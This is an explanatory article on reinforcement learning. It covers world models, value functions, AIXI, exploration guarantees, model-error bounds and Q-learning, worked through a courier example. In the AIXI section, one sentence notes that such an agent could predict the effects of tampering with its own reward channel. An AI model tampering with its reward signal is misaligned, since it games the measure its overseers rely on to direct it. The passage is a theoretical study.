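# The role of learned world models in reward-maximising agents and in accounts of intelligence

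## What are a world model, a reward and a policy?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent, such as a chess program or the controller of a robot arm, can learn to act by trial and error. The agent's only measure of success is a number called the reward, and its policy is the rule it uses to select actions. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts how their surroundings will respond to an action, and choose actions by comparing these predictions. Others learn directly which actions lead to reward.

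*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. He proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 turned the proposal into a program that learned a model from real experience, planned with it and acted in one loop.

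Researchers still disagree on two questions about such agents. The first is what the model and the reward each contribute to a choice, and whether an agent can collect a lot of reward without a model. The second is whether prediction must be central to any account of general intelligence. The answers to both depend on what "prediction" and "world model" mean, and each term has several definitions.

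### The loop between agent and environment

The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), divides a learning system into four parts: a policy, a reward, a value function that estimates future reward, and an optional model of the environment. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the loop in which these parts work, which runs in discrete time steps. At each step, the environment is in some state s and the agent takes an action a. One step later, the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r.

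The state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A state that does so has the Markov property, and the environment's behaviour then reduces to a set of probabilities, the transition function:

P(s′|s,a) = the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′

The transition function is a property of the environment, whether or not the agent knows it. A learned model is an estimate of that function and may be wrong.

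Anything the agent cannot change at will counts as part of its environment. This usually includes a robot's motors and sensors, even though they are physically part of the robot. It also includes the calculation of the reward, even if it runs on the robot's own circuits, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

Most agents never see the full state. They receive observations, such as a camera image, that reveal part of it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the history at time t as everything the agent has seen and done so far:

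hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In general, a policy maps the history to a probability for each available action. If the agent can see the state and knows the environment, the current state can replace the history, and π(a|s) denotes the probability that policy π takes action a in state s. If the state is hidden, an agent that knows the transition function can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After each action, the agent uses the transition function to predict the new state from its old belief, then uses Bayes' rule to correct that prediction with the new observation. Theoretical agents such as AIXI, which must handle a very broad class of environments, use whole histories.

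### Reward, return and value

The reward is a single number the agent receives at each step. Its use rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, which says that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of these numbers. On this view, the designer uses the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, but not how. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning. If it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. A utility function also ranks outcomes by number, but the agent need not receive that number as a signal.

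What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 10, so the return is finite even though the task never ends.

Returns depend on chance and on later choices, so an agent needs the average return. The value of a state under policy π, written V^π(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following π. The action value or Q-value, Q^π(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. V^*(s) and Q^*(s,a) are the values under the best possible policy.

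Situations can rank differently by reward than by value. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an agent that moves at random on a five-by-five grid, with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for each attempt to step off the edge. Any move from one square earns a reward of 10 but sends the agent to the border, where it is likely to incur penalties, so the square's value is only 8.8. Any move from another square earns 5 and sends the agent to a better-placed square, so its value is 5.3. An agent that compared rewards alone would overrate the first square and underrate the second.

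### A courier with two routes

A courier has one parcel and a choice of two routes. The road leads to a depot that pays 6 for the parcel, and the ferry leads to a market that pays 10. Either trip can fail, in which case the courier earns nothing.

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Reward | Probability × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Reaches the depot | 0.9 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Road | Fails | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
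| Ferry | Reaches the market | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Ferry | Fails | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities are the transition function, and the rewards define the task. Adding up the last column for each action gives Q-values of 5.4 for the road and 5.0 for the ferry. The best policy is always to take the road. Choosing between them with equal probability has a value of 5.2.

The day ends after one trip, so discounting plays no part. Suppose for a moment that the market also offers a return load, which pays a certain 2 on the next step, and let γ be 0.9. Reaching the market is now worth 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8, the ferry's Q-value rises to 0.5 × 11.8 = 5.9, and the ferry becomes the better choice. Nothing about the crossing itself has changed. The calculation folded the value of the next state into the value of the action, and repeating that step for every state gives the Bellman equation:

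V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γV^π(s′) ]

Here r(s,a,s′) is the expected reward for that transition. In words, the value of a state is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, where the average runs over the actions the policy might take and the states they might lead to. For the best policy, a maximum replaces the average over actions:

Q∗(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′,a′) ]

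The transition function appears in both equations, but an agent doesn't always need it to choose an action. An agent that has only the value of each state needs it to work out which states each action could lead to. An agent that has Q∗ can choose without it, by looking up the value of each action in its current state and taking the action with the largest value. Q∗ already includes the sum over successor states, and methods such as Q-learning estimate Q∗ from experience.

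Agents can rarely solve the equations exactly, so in practice they approximate the solution, with or without a model. An exact solution requires accurate knowledge of the dynamics, states with the Markov property and enough computation. Backgammon meets the first two conditions, but it has about 10²⁰ positions, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the computers of their day.

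### Four things called prediction

A program trained on many couriers' logbooks can continue a new one by estimating what comes next from the entries so far. This is called passive prediction. The program learns which events go together in records of actions that the couriers had reasons for taking.

Predicting the result of an action is a different task, as the ferry example shows. Suppose half of all days are calm and the rest are rough, and the ferry gets through with probability 0.9 on calm days and 0.1 on rough ones, which averages to the 0.5 in the table. The couriers who wrote the logbooks checked the weather and sailed only when it was calm, but they didn't record the weather, so in their records the ferry succeeds nine times in ten. A program that treats its own decision to sail as another logbook entry will infer that the day is calm and expect 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the ferry, when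 the correct expectation for a courier who cannot see the weather is 0.5 × 10 = 5.

*Shaking the foundations* (2021), a study of sequence models used for control, calls such errors delusions, meaning that the agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. The agent can avoid them by treating each action it chooses as an intervention and inferring nothing from it except its effects. This requires knowing what causes what, which the logbook alone may not supply. The problem disappears when no hidden factor influenced the recorded choices, so passive prediction is sometimes good enough. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, relates the distinction to computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates what seeing X indicates about Y from what doing X would cause. A further level covers counterfactuals, such as whether the road would have got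 the parcel through on a day when the ferry failed.

Value estimates are predictions too. Sutton and Barto describe values as predictions of rewards, and the courier's 5.4 predicts the reward from taking the road. But it contains almost no information about the journey itself. A road that succeeds nine times in ten and yields 6 when it does has the same Q-value as one that succeeds 54 times in a hundred and yields 10, or one that always succeeds and yields 5.4.

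Someone who knows the rewards can divide 5.4 by 6 to recover the probability of 0.9, even if the courier never stored it. An agent that makes no explicit forecasts can therefore still have implicit knowledge of its environment, in its policy as well as in its Q-values. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that accept a goal as an input. When such an agent is given a goal of the form "achieve this or achieve that", the option it pursues is evidence about which one is more likely to succeed. Whether a series of such choices must amount to a full model of the environment has to be settled by proof, and the answer depends on how many goals the agent can handle.

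### Three things called a world model

In model-based reinforcement learning, a world model is a simulator the agent uses to plan. The agent gives it a state and an action, gets back a predicted next state and reward, and repeats this from the predicted state to look further ahead. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists three properties that distinguish such a model from other predictors: its predictions depend on the agent's action, it can run for many steps, and its output is used to make decisions. The logbook program lacks the first property if it only continues records, however accurately it does so.

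Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often use "world model" in a weaker sense, to mean an internal representation of the current state. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose that a network contains a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, converts its internal activity into a simplified description of the world. In their example, a network receives images from a robot vacuum cleaner's camera, and a simple function of the network's activity gives the robot's position on a floor plan. To rule out trivial cases, they count a model as learned only if no equally simple function could extract the same description from the raw input.

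The definition does not require the network to simulate the effects of actions. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and by this standard the unit is a model of the reviewer's state of mind. Good performance alone is not enough. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, and they see little use in saying it has a model of the game.

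Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within a known bound. They ask whether an outsider could compute one from the agent's policy alone, regardless of how the agent stores the information. They explicitly exclude representations of only the current state.

Something can be a world model in one of these senses but not in another. The tic-tac-toe list would work as a simulator, but Li and colleagues would not call it a model. The review-reading unit passes their test but is useless for planning. The claim that a system "has a world model" can therefore be true in one paper and false in another, even if both papers describe the system in the same way.

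Papers from 2026 do not agree on what "world model" means. Zidan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning researchers often define the term narrowly, as a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, while the wider field increasingly applies it to general-purpose simulators that support causal and counterfactual reasoning. They say these differing uses have fragmented the literature, with groups working in relative isolation. Zhu, writing in October, finds the term applied to video generators and to systems that jointly produce predictions and actions, and notes that even a policy can count as containing a model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* defines a world model as a model of how the physical world changes, compressed under limited computing resources, and argues that it should serve understanding first and prediction second. This definition would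 exclude a perfect simulator of chess, because chess is not a physical system, so it is too narrow for a general theory of choice.

For questions about how agents choose, it is most useful to define a world model broadly, as anything that lets an agent, or someone who queries the agent, predict what its environment will do next given an action. Simulators qualify, and so do models that an outsider recovers from an agent's behaviour, which are usually called implicit world models if nobody built the agent to hold one. A representation of the current state does not qualify unless it is combined with a way to predict how actions change that state. An agent is model-based if it learns such predictions and uses them to choose actions. It is model-free if it learns values or a policy directly, even if an outsider could extract a model from what it has learned.

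## How do a learned model and a reward function combine in a choice?

In decision theory, an agent's beliefs give the probability of each outcome, and its utilities give the worth of each outcome. The agent chooses the option with the largest sum of probability times worth. The courier's 5.4 for the road (0.9 × 6) is such a sum. A learning agent applies the same rule with probabilities it estimates from experience. These estimates can mislead it in several ways, and an observer who sees only its choices may be unable to distinguish its beliefs from its values.

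### Expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule for known probabilities in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They considered preferences among lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. In its modern form, their theorem has four axioms: the agent can compare any two lotteries; its preferences never run in a circle; no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else; and mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. An agent that satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Only the zero and the unit of that function are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so doubling every utility or adding 3 to each changes no choice.

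Real decisions rarely come with stated odds. The statistician Leonard Savage therefore derived probability and utility together, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He divided the agent's uncertainty into states, such as "the road is open" and "the road is blocked", and defined an act f as any assignment of a consequence to each state. If preferences among acts obey his axioms, the agent behaves as if it maximised

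EU(f) = Σₛ P(s) u(f(s))

for one probability function P and one utility function u. The best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires the agent to ignore any states in which the acts it is comparing have the same consequence. People often violate it in experiments, so many economists and philosophers treat the theorem as a standard for coherent choice and not as a description of behaviour.

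Savage measured beliefs with bets. Suppose the courier can choose between a bet that pays a coin if the road is open and a bet that pays the same coin if a wheel comes up red, which has a known chance p. If the courier has no preference when p = 0.9, then the courier's P(open) = 0.9. The coin's value cancels out because both bets offer the same prize.

Reinforcement learning still multiplies probability by worth, but the probabilities depend on the agent's action. The Bellman equation replaces P(s) with the transition function P(s′|s,a), and u with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

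### AIXI, step by step

AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's account of how an agent should act if it has unlimited computing power but does not know how its environment works. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts with the easier case of an agent that knows the environment's true probabilities, μ. At each step k, up to a final step m, this agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept made up of an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ.

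At the final step, the agent computes the average reward for each action and takes the action with the highest average. One step earlier, it again averages over the possible percepts, but adds to the reward for each percept the best average it could then get at the final step. The agent repeats this back to the present, alternating between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts, a calculation computer scientists call expectimax. The order matters because the agent will see each percept before it chooses its next action, so it can plan, for example, to take the road tomorrow if the ferry fails today.

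For an agent that does not know μ, Hutter turned to a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, with random coin flips as its input. The flips spell out a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). The probability that the output begins with a sequence x is therefore

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

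A 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple explanations dominate, but every program that fits the data contributes something. Solomonoff proved that predictions based on ξ converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable distribution μ generates the data. For a sequence of bits, the expected squared errors over infinitely many steps sum to at most ½ ln 2 × K(μ) plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Since this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

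AIXI gives each program the agent's actions as input, so that every program q is a candidate environment that turns actions into percepts:

ξ(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q that output o₁r₁…oₘrₘ when their input is a₁…aₘ

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, which puts ξ in the place of μ. The brackets after "max" and Σ contain what each ranges over:

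aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × ξ(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The agent needs no extra rule to learn. Programs that would have produced different percepts from those the agent has seen drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their relative weights. This is Bayes' rule for hypotheses that make definite predictions. The sum also covers noisy environments, because a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce them.

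A mixture of two programs illustrates how the parts work together. In both, the road always pays 6. In a 3-bit program the ferry never pays, and in a 4-bit program it always pays 10. Their weights of 1/8 and 1/16 correspond to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. With one trip left, the ferry's expected payoff is about 3.3, so the courier takes the road. With four trips left, staying on the road yields 24. Trying the ferry first yields 40 if it pays. If it doesn't, the courier knows which program is right and returns to the road for the remaining three trips, collecting 18. The average is 1/3 × 40 + 2/3 × 18, or about 25.3, so the ferry is now the better first choice. The courier explores without a curiosity bonus because expectimax accounts for how the courier will use what it learns.

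AIXI receives its reward as part of each percept and predicts it with the same mixture it uses for the rest of the percept, so it has no separate description of what is rewarding. *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* (Hutter, 2003) describes this as absorbing an unknown loss function into the unknown environment. The agent's utility is then the sum of the numbers on one input channel, and the agent has to learn what produces them. The same agent can therefore learn chess or driving, but it can also predict what would happen if it tampered with the channel.

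No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter's restricted version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs with a maximum length l and a maximum running time t, and still needs computing time on the order of t × 2^l. A practical approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Two later universal agents, Self-AIXI and AIQI, organise the calculation differently.

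### Why acting is more than induction

Hutter claims that active problems, such as playing games, do not reduce to induction, meaning the passive prediction of a sequence. In induction, the predictor's guesses do not affect the sequence, and the next symbol reveals the right answer whatever the guess was, so the best strategy is to make the best guess at each step. But in chess, a move can be good because it leads to a win forty moves later.

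An agent also has to use some of its actions to gather information. In one of Hutter's examples, a single action out of a very large number earns a reward and all the others earn nothing. A lock with 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations works the same way. Twenty bits are enough to specify the right combination, and for a sequence of that complexity, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared prediction error is about 7, plus a constant. But an agent at the lock may need 2²⁰ − 1 failed attempts, because each failure rules out only one combination. This holds for every learning method, so a bound that depends only on the environment's complexity, though it works well for prediction, is of little use for action.

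Mistakes can also be irreversible. Hutter describes a pair of environments in which the first action leads either to a reward of 1 at every later step or to a reward of 0 forever. The environments differ only in which action has which effect, and the agent cannot find out which environment it is in before it acts. Either choice therefore leads to a reward of 0 forever in one of the two environments.

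These examples do not show that an agent needs knowledge other than predictions, since everything AIXI knows about its environment is in ξ, which is Solomonoff's predictor conditioned on actions. But a predictor has no rule for choosing actions, and its data may not cover actions the agent never takes.

### When good predictions lead to bad choices

AIXI's predictions converge to the truth only for the actions it takes. Hutter (2000) pointed out in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that this is not enough to choose well, because the agent must also be right about the alternatives. A courier who takes the road every day will learn to predict the road perfectly, but if they wrongly underrate the ferry, nothing they see will correct the mistake.

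How much an agent explores depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. Suppose that in the two-program example the program with the good ferry were 13 bits long instead of 4. Its probability would fall to about 1 in 1,000, and the ferry would be worth trying only if the courier had more than 1,536 trips ahead of it.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a prior can suppress exploration almost completely. They scale values to lie between 0 and 1 and take any computable routine π. Starting from a prior ξ, they define an environment ν that matches the predictions of ξ while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The new prior gives ν weight ½ and ξ weight ε/2. While the agent follows π, both make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights, and ν keeps a probability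 of 1/(1 + ε). Departing from π therefore has value at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent will stick to π as long as it expects π to have a value greater than ε.

For example, with ε = 0.1, departing is worth at most 0.091, so almost any mediocre routine looks better to the agent. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for every correctly predicted bit, such an agent can get stuck in a routine that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

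Leike and Hutter call this prior unnatural, but a principle that excludes it is hard to find, because AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal computer and nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction, since switching computers changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but there is no such guarantee for action.

The same paper undermines earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. Hutter had proved AIXI to be Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy, because for any policy and any rival that acts differently, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. Ranking policies by their average value over all environments, weighted by the prior, does not help much either,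 because the prior depends on the choice of universal computer. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, some choice makes its score nearly the highest possible.

An obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) examines how well this can work. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every one of them, its value converges to the best value still available. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall need only vanish on average over time, so the agent can keep running occasional experiments that lose reward. The paper proves that, if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments.

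The proof considers an environment in which the action "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must stop making long runs of "down" after some time T, because each such run lowers its value. Suppose the environment is changed so that, after T, a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never makes such a run, so it receives the same rewards as before and behaves in the same way. From then on, its value never exceeds ½, although at least ¾ is available.

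This argument need not hold for a policy that uses chance. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs such a policy, Inq, which is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, as long as the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often, so it loses less and less reward by exploring. But it never stops exploring for good, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it considers experiments of every length, so it can try a run of "down" of any length.

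Even strong asymptotic optimality is a poor guarantee in a dangerous environment. An agent stuck in an inescapable state with no reward counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that no agent can earn near-maximal reward forever. They prove that, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, whom it consults less and less often. In the long run, this agent performs at least as well as the mentor, which is a more modest goal than achieving the best possible value.

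### How model errors compound

An agent that had explored everything would probably still have a slightly inaccurate model. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in their work on exploration, limits how far such inaccuracy can distort the value of a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1, so that no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). If P̂ is the model's estimate of the transition function, the error ε is a number such that, for every state and action,

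Σₛ′ |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)| ≤ ε

An error of 0.01 means that the model puts half a percentage point of probability on the wrong next states. That half point counts twice in the sum because the sum includes both the states given too little probability and those given too much.

To derive the lemma, take a policy that chooses action a in state s, and assume that the model has the right reward for every state and action. Let V be the policy's value in the environment and V̂ its value in the model. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other cancels the reward. Adding and subtracting γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a)V(s′) then gives

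V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σₛ′ [P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)] V(s′) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The sum with P − P̂ is the effect of a wrong prediction at the current step. At worst, the model moves ε/2 of the probability between a state worth 1/(1 − γ) and a state worth 0, which changes the value by ε/(2(1 − γ)). The sum with V − V̂ is an average of the gaps in later states, so it cannot exceed the largest gap in any state, Δ. Therefore

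Δ ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)²)

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0099/0.0002 = 49.5. The largest possible value is 100, so an error of half a percentage point per step could distort a policy's value by almost half the scale. With γ = 0.9, the same error gives a bound of 0.45 out of 10. The factor 1 − γ is squared because a wrong step can affect all the reward that follows, and about 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. Errors in the predicted reward distort the value less, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. If every predicted reward were wrong by 0.01, the value would change by at most 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.99.

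Lobel and Parr found that the 49.5 is too pessimistic. The derivation allows the model to misplace another ε/2 of probability at every step, even though some of that probability has already gone astray. They instead track the overlap between the true and the predicted distribution over states. After t steps it is at least (1 − ε/2)^t, which in the example is about 61% after 100 steps. With accurate rewards, this leads to

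|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

or 33.1 for the same numbers. The difference grows with the error: at ε = 0.05, the older bound is 247.5, more than the largest possible value, and the new one is 71.2.

No smaller bound is possible, because a simple case reaches it. The true environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model includes a 0.5% chance per step of permanently entering a state with no reward. The true value is 100, and the value computed from the model is 66.9.

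When the agent uses the model to choose a policy, it could lose up to 66.2, because the model may undervalue the best policy by up to 33.1 and overvalue another by the same amount.

These are worst cases, and a mistake about something irrelevant to the reward does no harm. Because Lobel and Parr's bound is tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training models for a better objective rather than from sharper analysis. The lemma also assumes that the model is accurate for every action, and an agent that explores too little doesn't have such a model. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma for models trained on data from one policy. This version adds a term that grows as the policy being evaluated departs from the one that collected the data.

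### Can choices reveal beliefs and utilities separately?

Inside AIXI, or any agent that plans with an explicit model, probabilities and rewards are separate quantities. Someone who observes only the agent's choices sees just the effect of their product. The road's expected reward of 5.4, for example, could come from a 0.54 probability of a reward of 10 or a 0.9 probability of a reward of 6.

Savage's bets address the problem by assuming that a coin is worth the same to the courier whether or not the road is open. Under that assumption, the chance of an open road is 0.9 and the payment is worth 6. Without it, an observer can replace P(s) with any other probabilities P′(s) that are nonzero for the same states, multiply the utilities in each state by P(s)/P′(s), and leave every expected utility unchanged. For example, lowering the chance of an open road from 0.9 to 0.54 multiplies utilities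 by 1.67 when the road is open, which turns the 6 into 10, and by 0.22 when it is blocked. A courier with these new beliefs and values would make all the same bets.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the problem arises even with money. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 150 yen in another. A trader is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first state and winning a dollar in the second. If a dollar has the same worth in both states, the trader must consider them equally likely. But the same prizes can be described as 100 yen in the first state and 150 yen in the second. If a yen has the same worth in both states, the trader must assign a probability of 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second.

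Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only if we assume that a consequence is worth the same in every state. His axioms guarantee that some description of this kind fits the agent's preferences, but not that its probabilities match the agent's beliefs. To check whether they match, an observer needs to know of a prize that is worth the same to the agent in every state, or needs independent evidence about the agent's beliefs.

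Savage's framework also requires preferences among acts that nobody could perform, such as one that gets the parcel to the depot even if every route is blocked. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the central theorem. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, agents rank propositions, including ones about their own acts. The desirability D(A) of a proposition A is the average worth of the ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A.

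This framework leaves beliefs even less certain. Suppose an agent considers a good outcome worth 1 and a bad outcome worth −1 to be equally likely. Its preferences are the same as those of an agent for whom the good outcome has probability 0.75 and worth ⅔, and the bad outcome has probability 0.25 and worth −2. Both times, probability times worth is ½ for the good outcome and −½ for the bad one. In general, if the scale puts the agent's overall prospects at 0, the following change preserves every preference, for any constant c that keeps 1 + cD(A) positive:

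P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cD(A)) and D′(A) = D(A)/(1 + cD(A))

The probabilities become unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then only c = 0 keeps the bracket positive for every proposition. Otherwise the observer needs other data. James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) adds the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely.

So far the agent has been rational, meaning that it maximises expected utility. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent as a reward function together with a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy, possibly badly. A courier who always takes the road could be maximising the rewards in the original table, minimising the negatives of those rewards, or taking the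 road out of habit, regardless of reward. All three explanations produce the same policy, so we cannot distinguish them by observing more of the same behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation may lead an observer to the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that degenerate explanations, such as the minimiser and the creature of habit, are almost as simple as any explanation that fits. They argue that a realistic account of a person's values and biases would probably be more complex. An observer therefore has to add assumptions about rationality. For example, assuming that the agent usually picks the better option rules out the minimiser. Assuming only that its choices are optimal is too weak, because every policy is optimal if all rewards are zero.

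An artificial agent's beliefs are easier to infer from its choices if an experimenter can set the reward or the goal and the agent reliably pursues it. The utility is then known, so the choices are evidence about beliefs alone. Richens and colleagues rely on this when they recover a model of the environment from the policy of an agent that accepts many goals.

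## Can an agent maximise reward without a model of its environment?

An agent with one fixed reward has little reason to store its beliefs and its values separately. Q-learning combines them and stores only the expected return of each action, and the simplest policy-gradient methods don't store even that. Both can learn to act well in small environments. In 2026, two researchers proved that an agent without a model can also come close to the best possible performance in a very broad class of environments. Their agent still makes predictions, but it doesn't predict what it will observe.

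### Q-learning

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his doctoral thesis of 1989. In its simplest form, the agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s,a), for every action in every state. It takes an action, usually the one with the largest number in its current state, and receives a reward r and a new state s′. It then looks up the largest number listed for s′, which is its current estimate of the best return available from there. Adding the reward to the discounted value of that estimate gives a fresh figure for what the action was worth, and the agent moves the old number part of the way towards it:

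Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The step size α sets how far the number moves. At α = 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way.

The Q-learning update rule is the Bellman equation for Q∗ without the transition function. That equation averages over all possible next states, but a Q-learner sees one at a time, so it averages gradually over many visits. It can forget the next state, s′, after each update, so its table predicts only return. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table's values converge to Q∗ if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

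The courier's day ends after one trip, so there is no next state and the target is just the reward. Suppose the courier has learned values of 5.4 for the road and 5.0 for the ferry, and the market then raises its payment from 10 to 12. The ferry still gets through half the time, so it is now worth 0.5 × 12 = 6.0 and is the better choice.

A planner given the new figure replaces the 10 with 12, multiplies by the 0.5 it already has to get 6, and takes the ferry the next morning. A Q-learner has only the combined figure of 5.0, so it has to take the ferry to learn the new value. With a step size of 0.1, each ferry trip closes a tenth of the remaining gap on average, so the average estimate after n trips is 6 − 0.9ⁿ. This average reaches 5.34 after four trips and 5.41 after five, just above the road's 5.4. Individual couriers will vary a lot, since a successful first trip raises the estimate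 to 5.7 and a failed one lowers it to 4.5.

If the road's estimate stays at 5.4, a courier who always takes the action with the larger number will never make those five trips. One who picks an action at random on one day in ten will sail on one day in twenty, and will need about 100 days. (In practice the road's estimate moves too. A single failed road trip would cut it to 4.86 and send the courier to the ferry by accident.)

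The planner's advantage depends on what has changed and whether the planner is told about it. If the ferry had become more reliable instead, the planner too would have had to learn this from experience. If it hadn't been told the price, it too would have had to reach the market to find out.

### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Ronald Williams published the best-known early version, REINFORCE, in 1992. The policy depends on adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent acts, waits to see the return G, and then makes the action it took more likely, by an amount proportional to G:

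θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction in which to change the parameters so that action a becomes more probable in state s.

For the courier, a single parameter is enough. Let the probability of taking the ferry be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that θ = 0 means an even chance and a larger θ favours the ferry. The rule then says that θ rises by αG(1 − p) after a ferry trip and falls by αGp after a road trip. The courier sails with probability p and earns 6.0 on average when it does. It takes the road with probability 1 − p and earns 5.4. The average change per day is therefore

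p × α(1 − p) × 6.0 − (1 − p) × αp × 5.4 = αp(1 − p) × 0.6

This is positive, so over time the courier shifts to the ferry. The difference between the two Q-values drives the shift, even though the courier has only θ and has not calculated either Q-value.

A single update can change the policy in the wrong direction. A road trip that pays 6 makes the road more likely, although the road is the worse choice, and only the average update over many days is in the right direction. Learning also slows when the policy has nearly settled. The average change is 0.15α per day at p = ½, but only about 0.006α for a courier who had become 99% certain to take the road under the old prices. Like the Q-learner, this courier learns about the ferry only by taking it.

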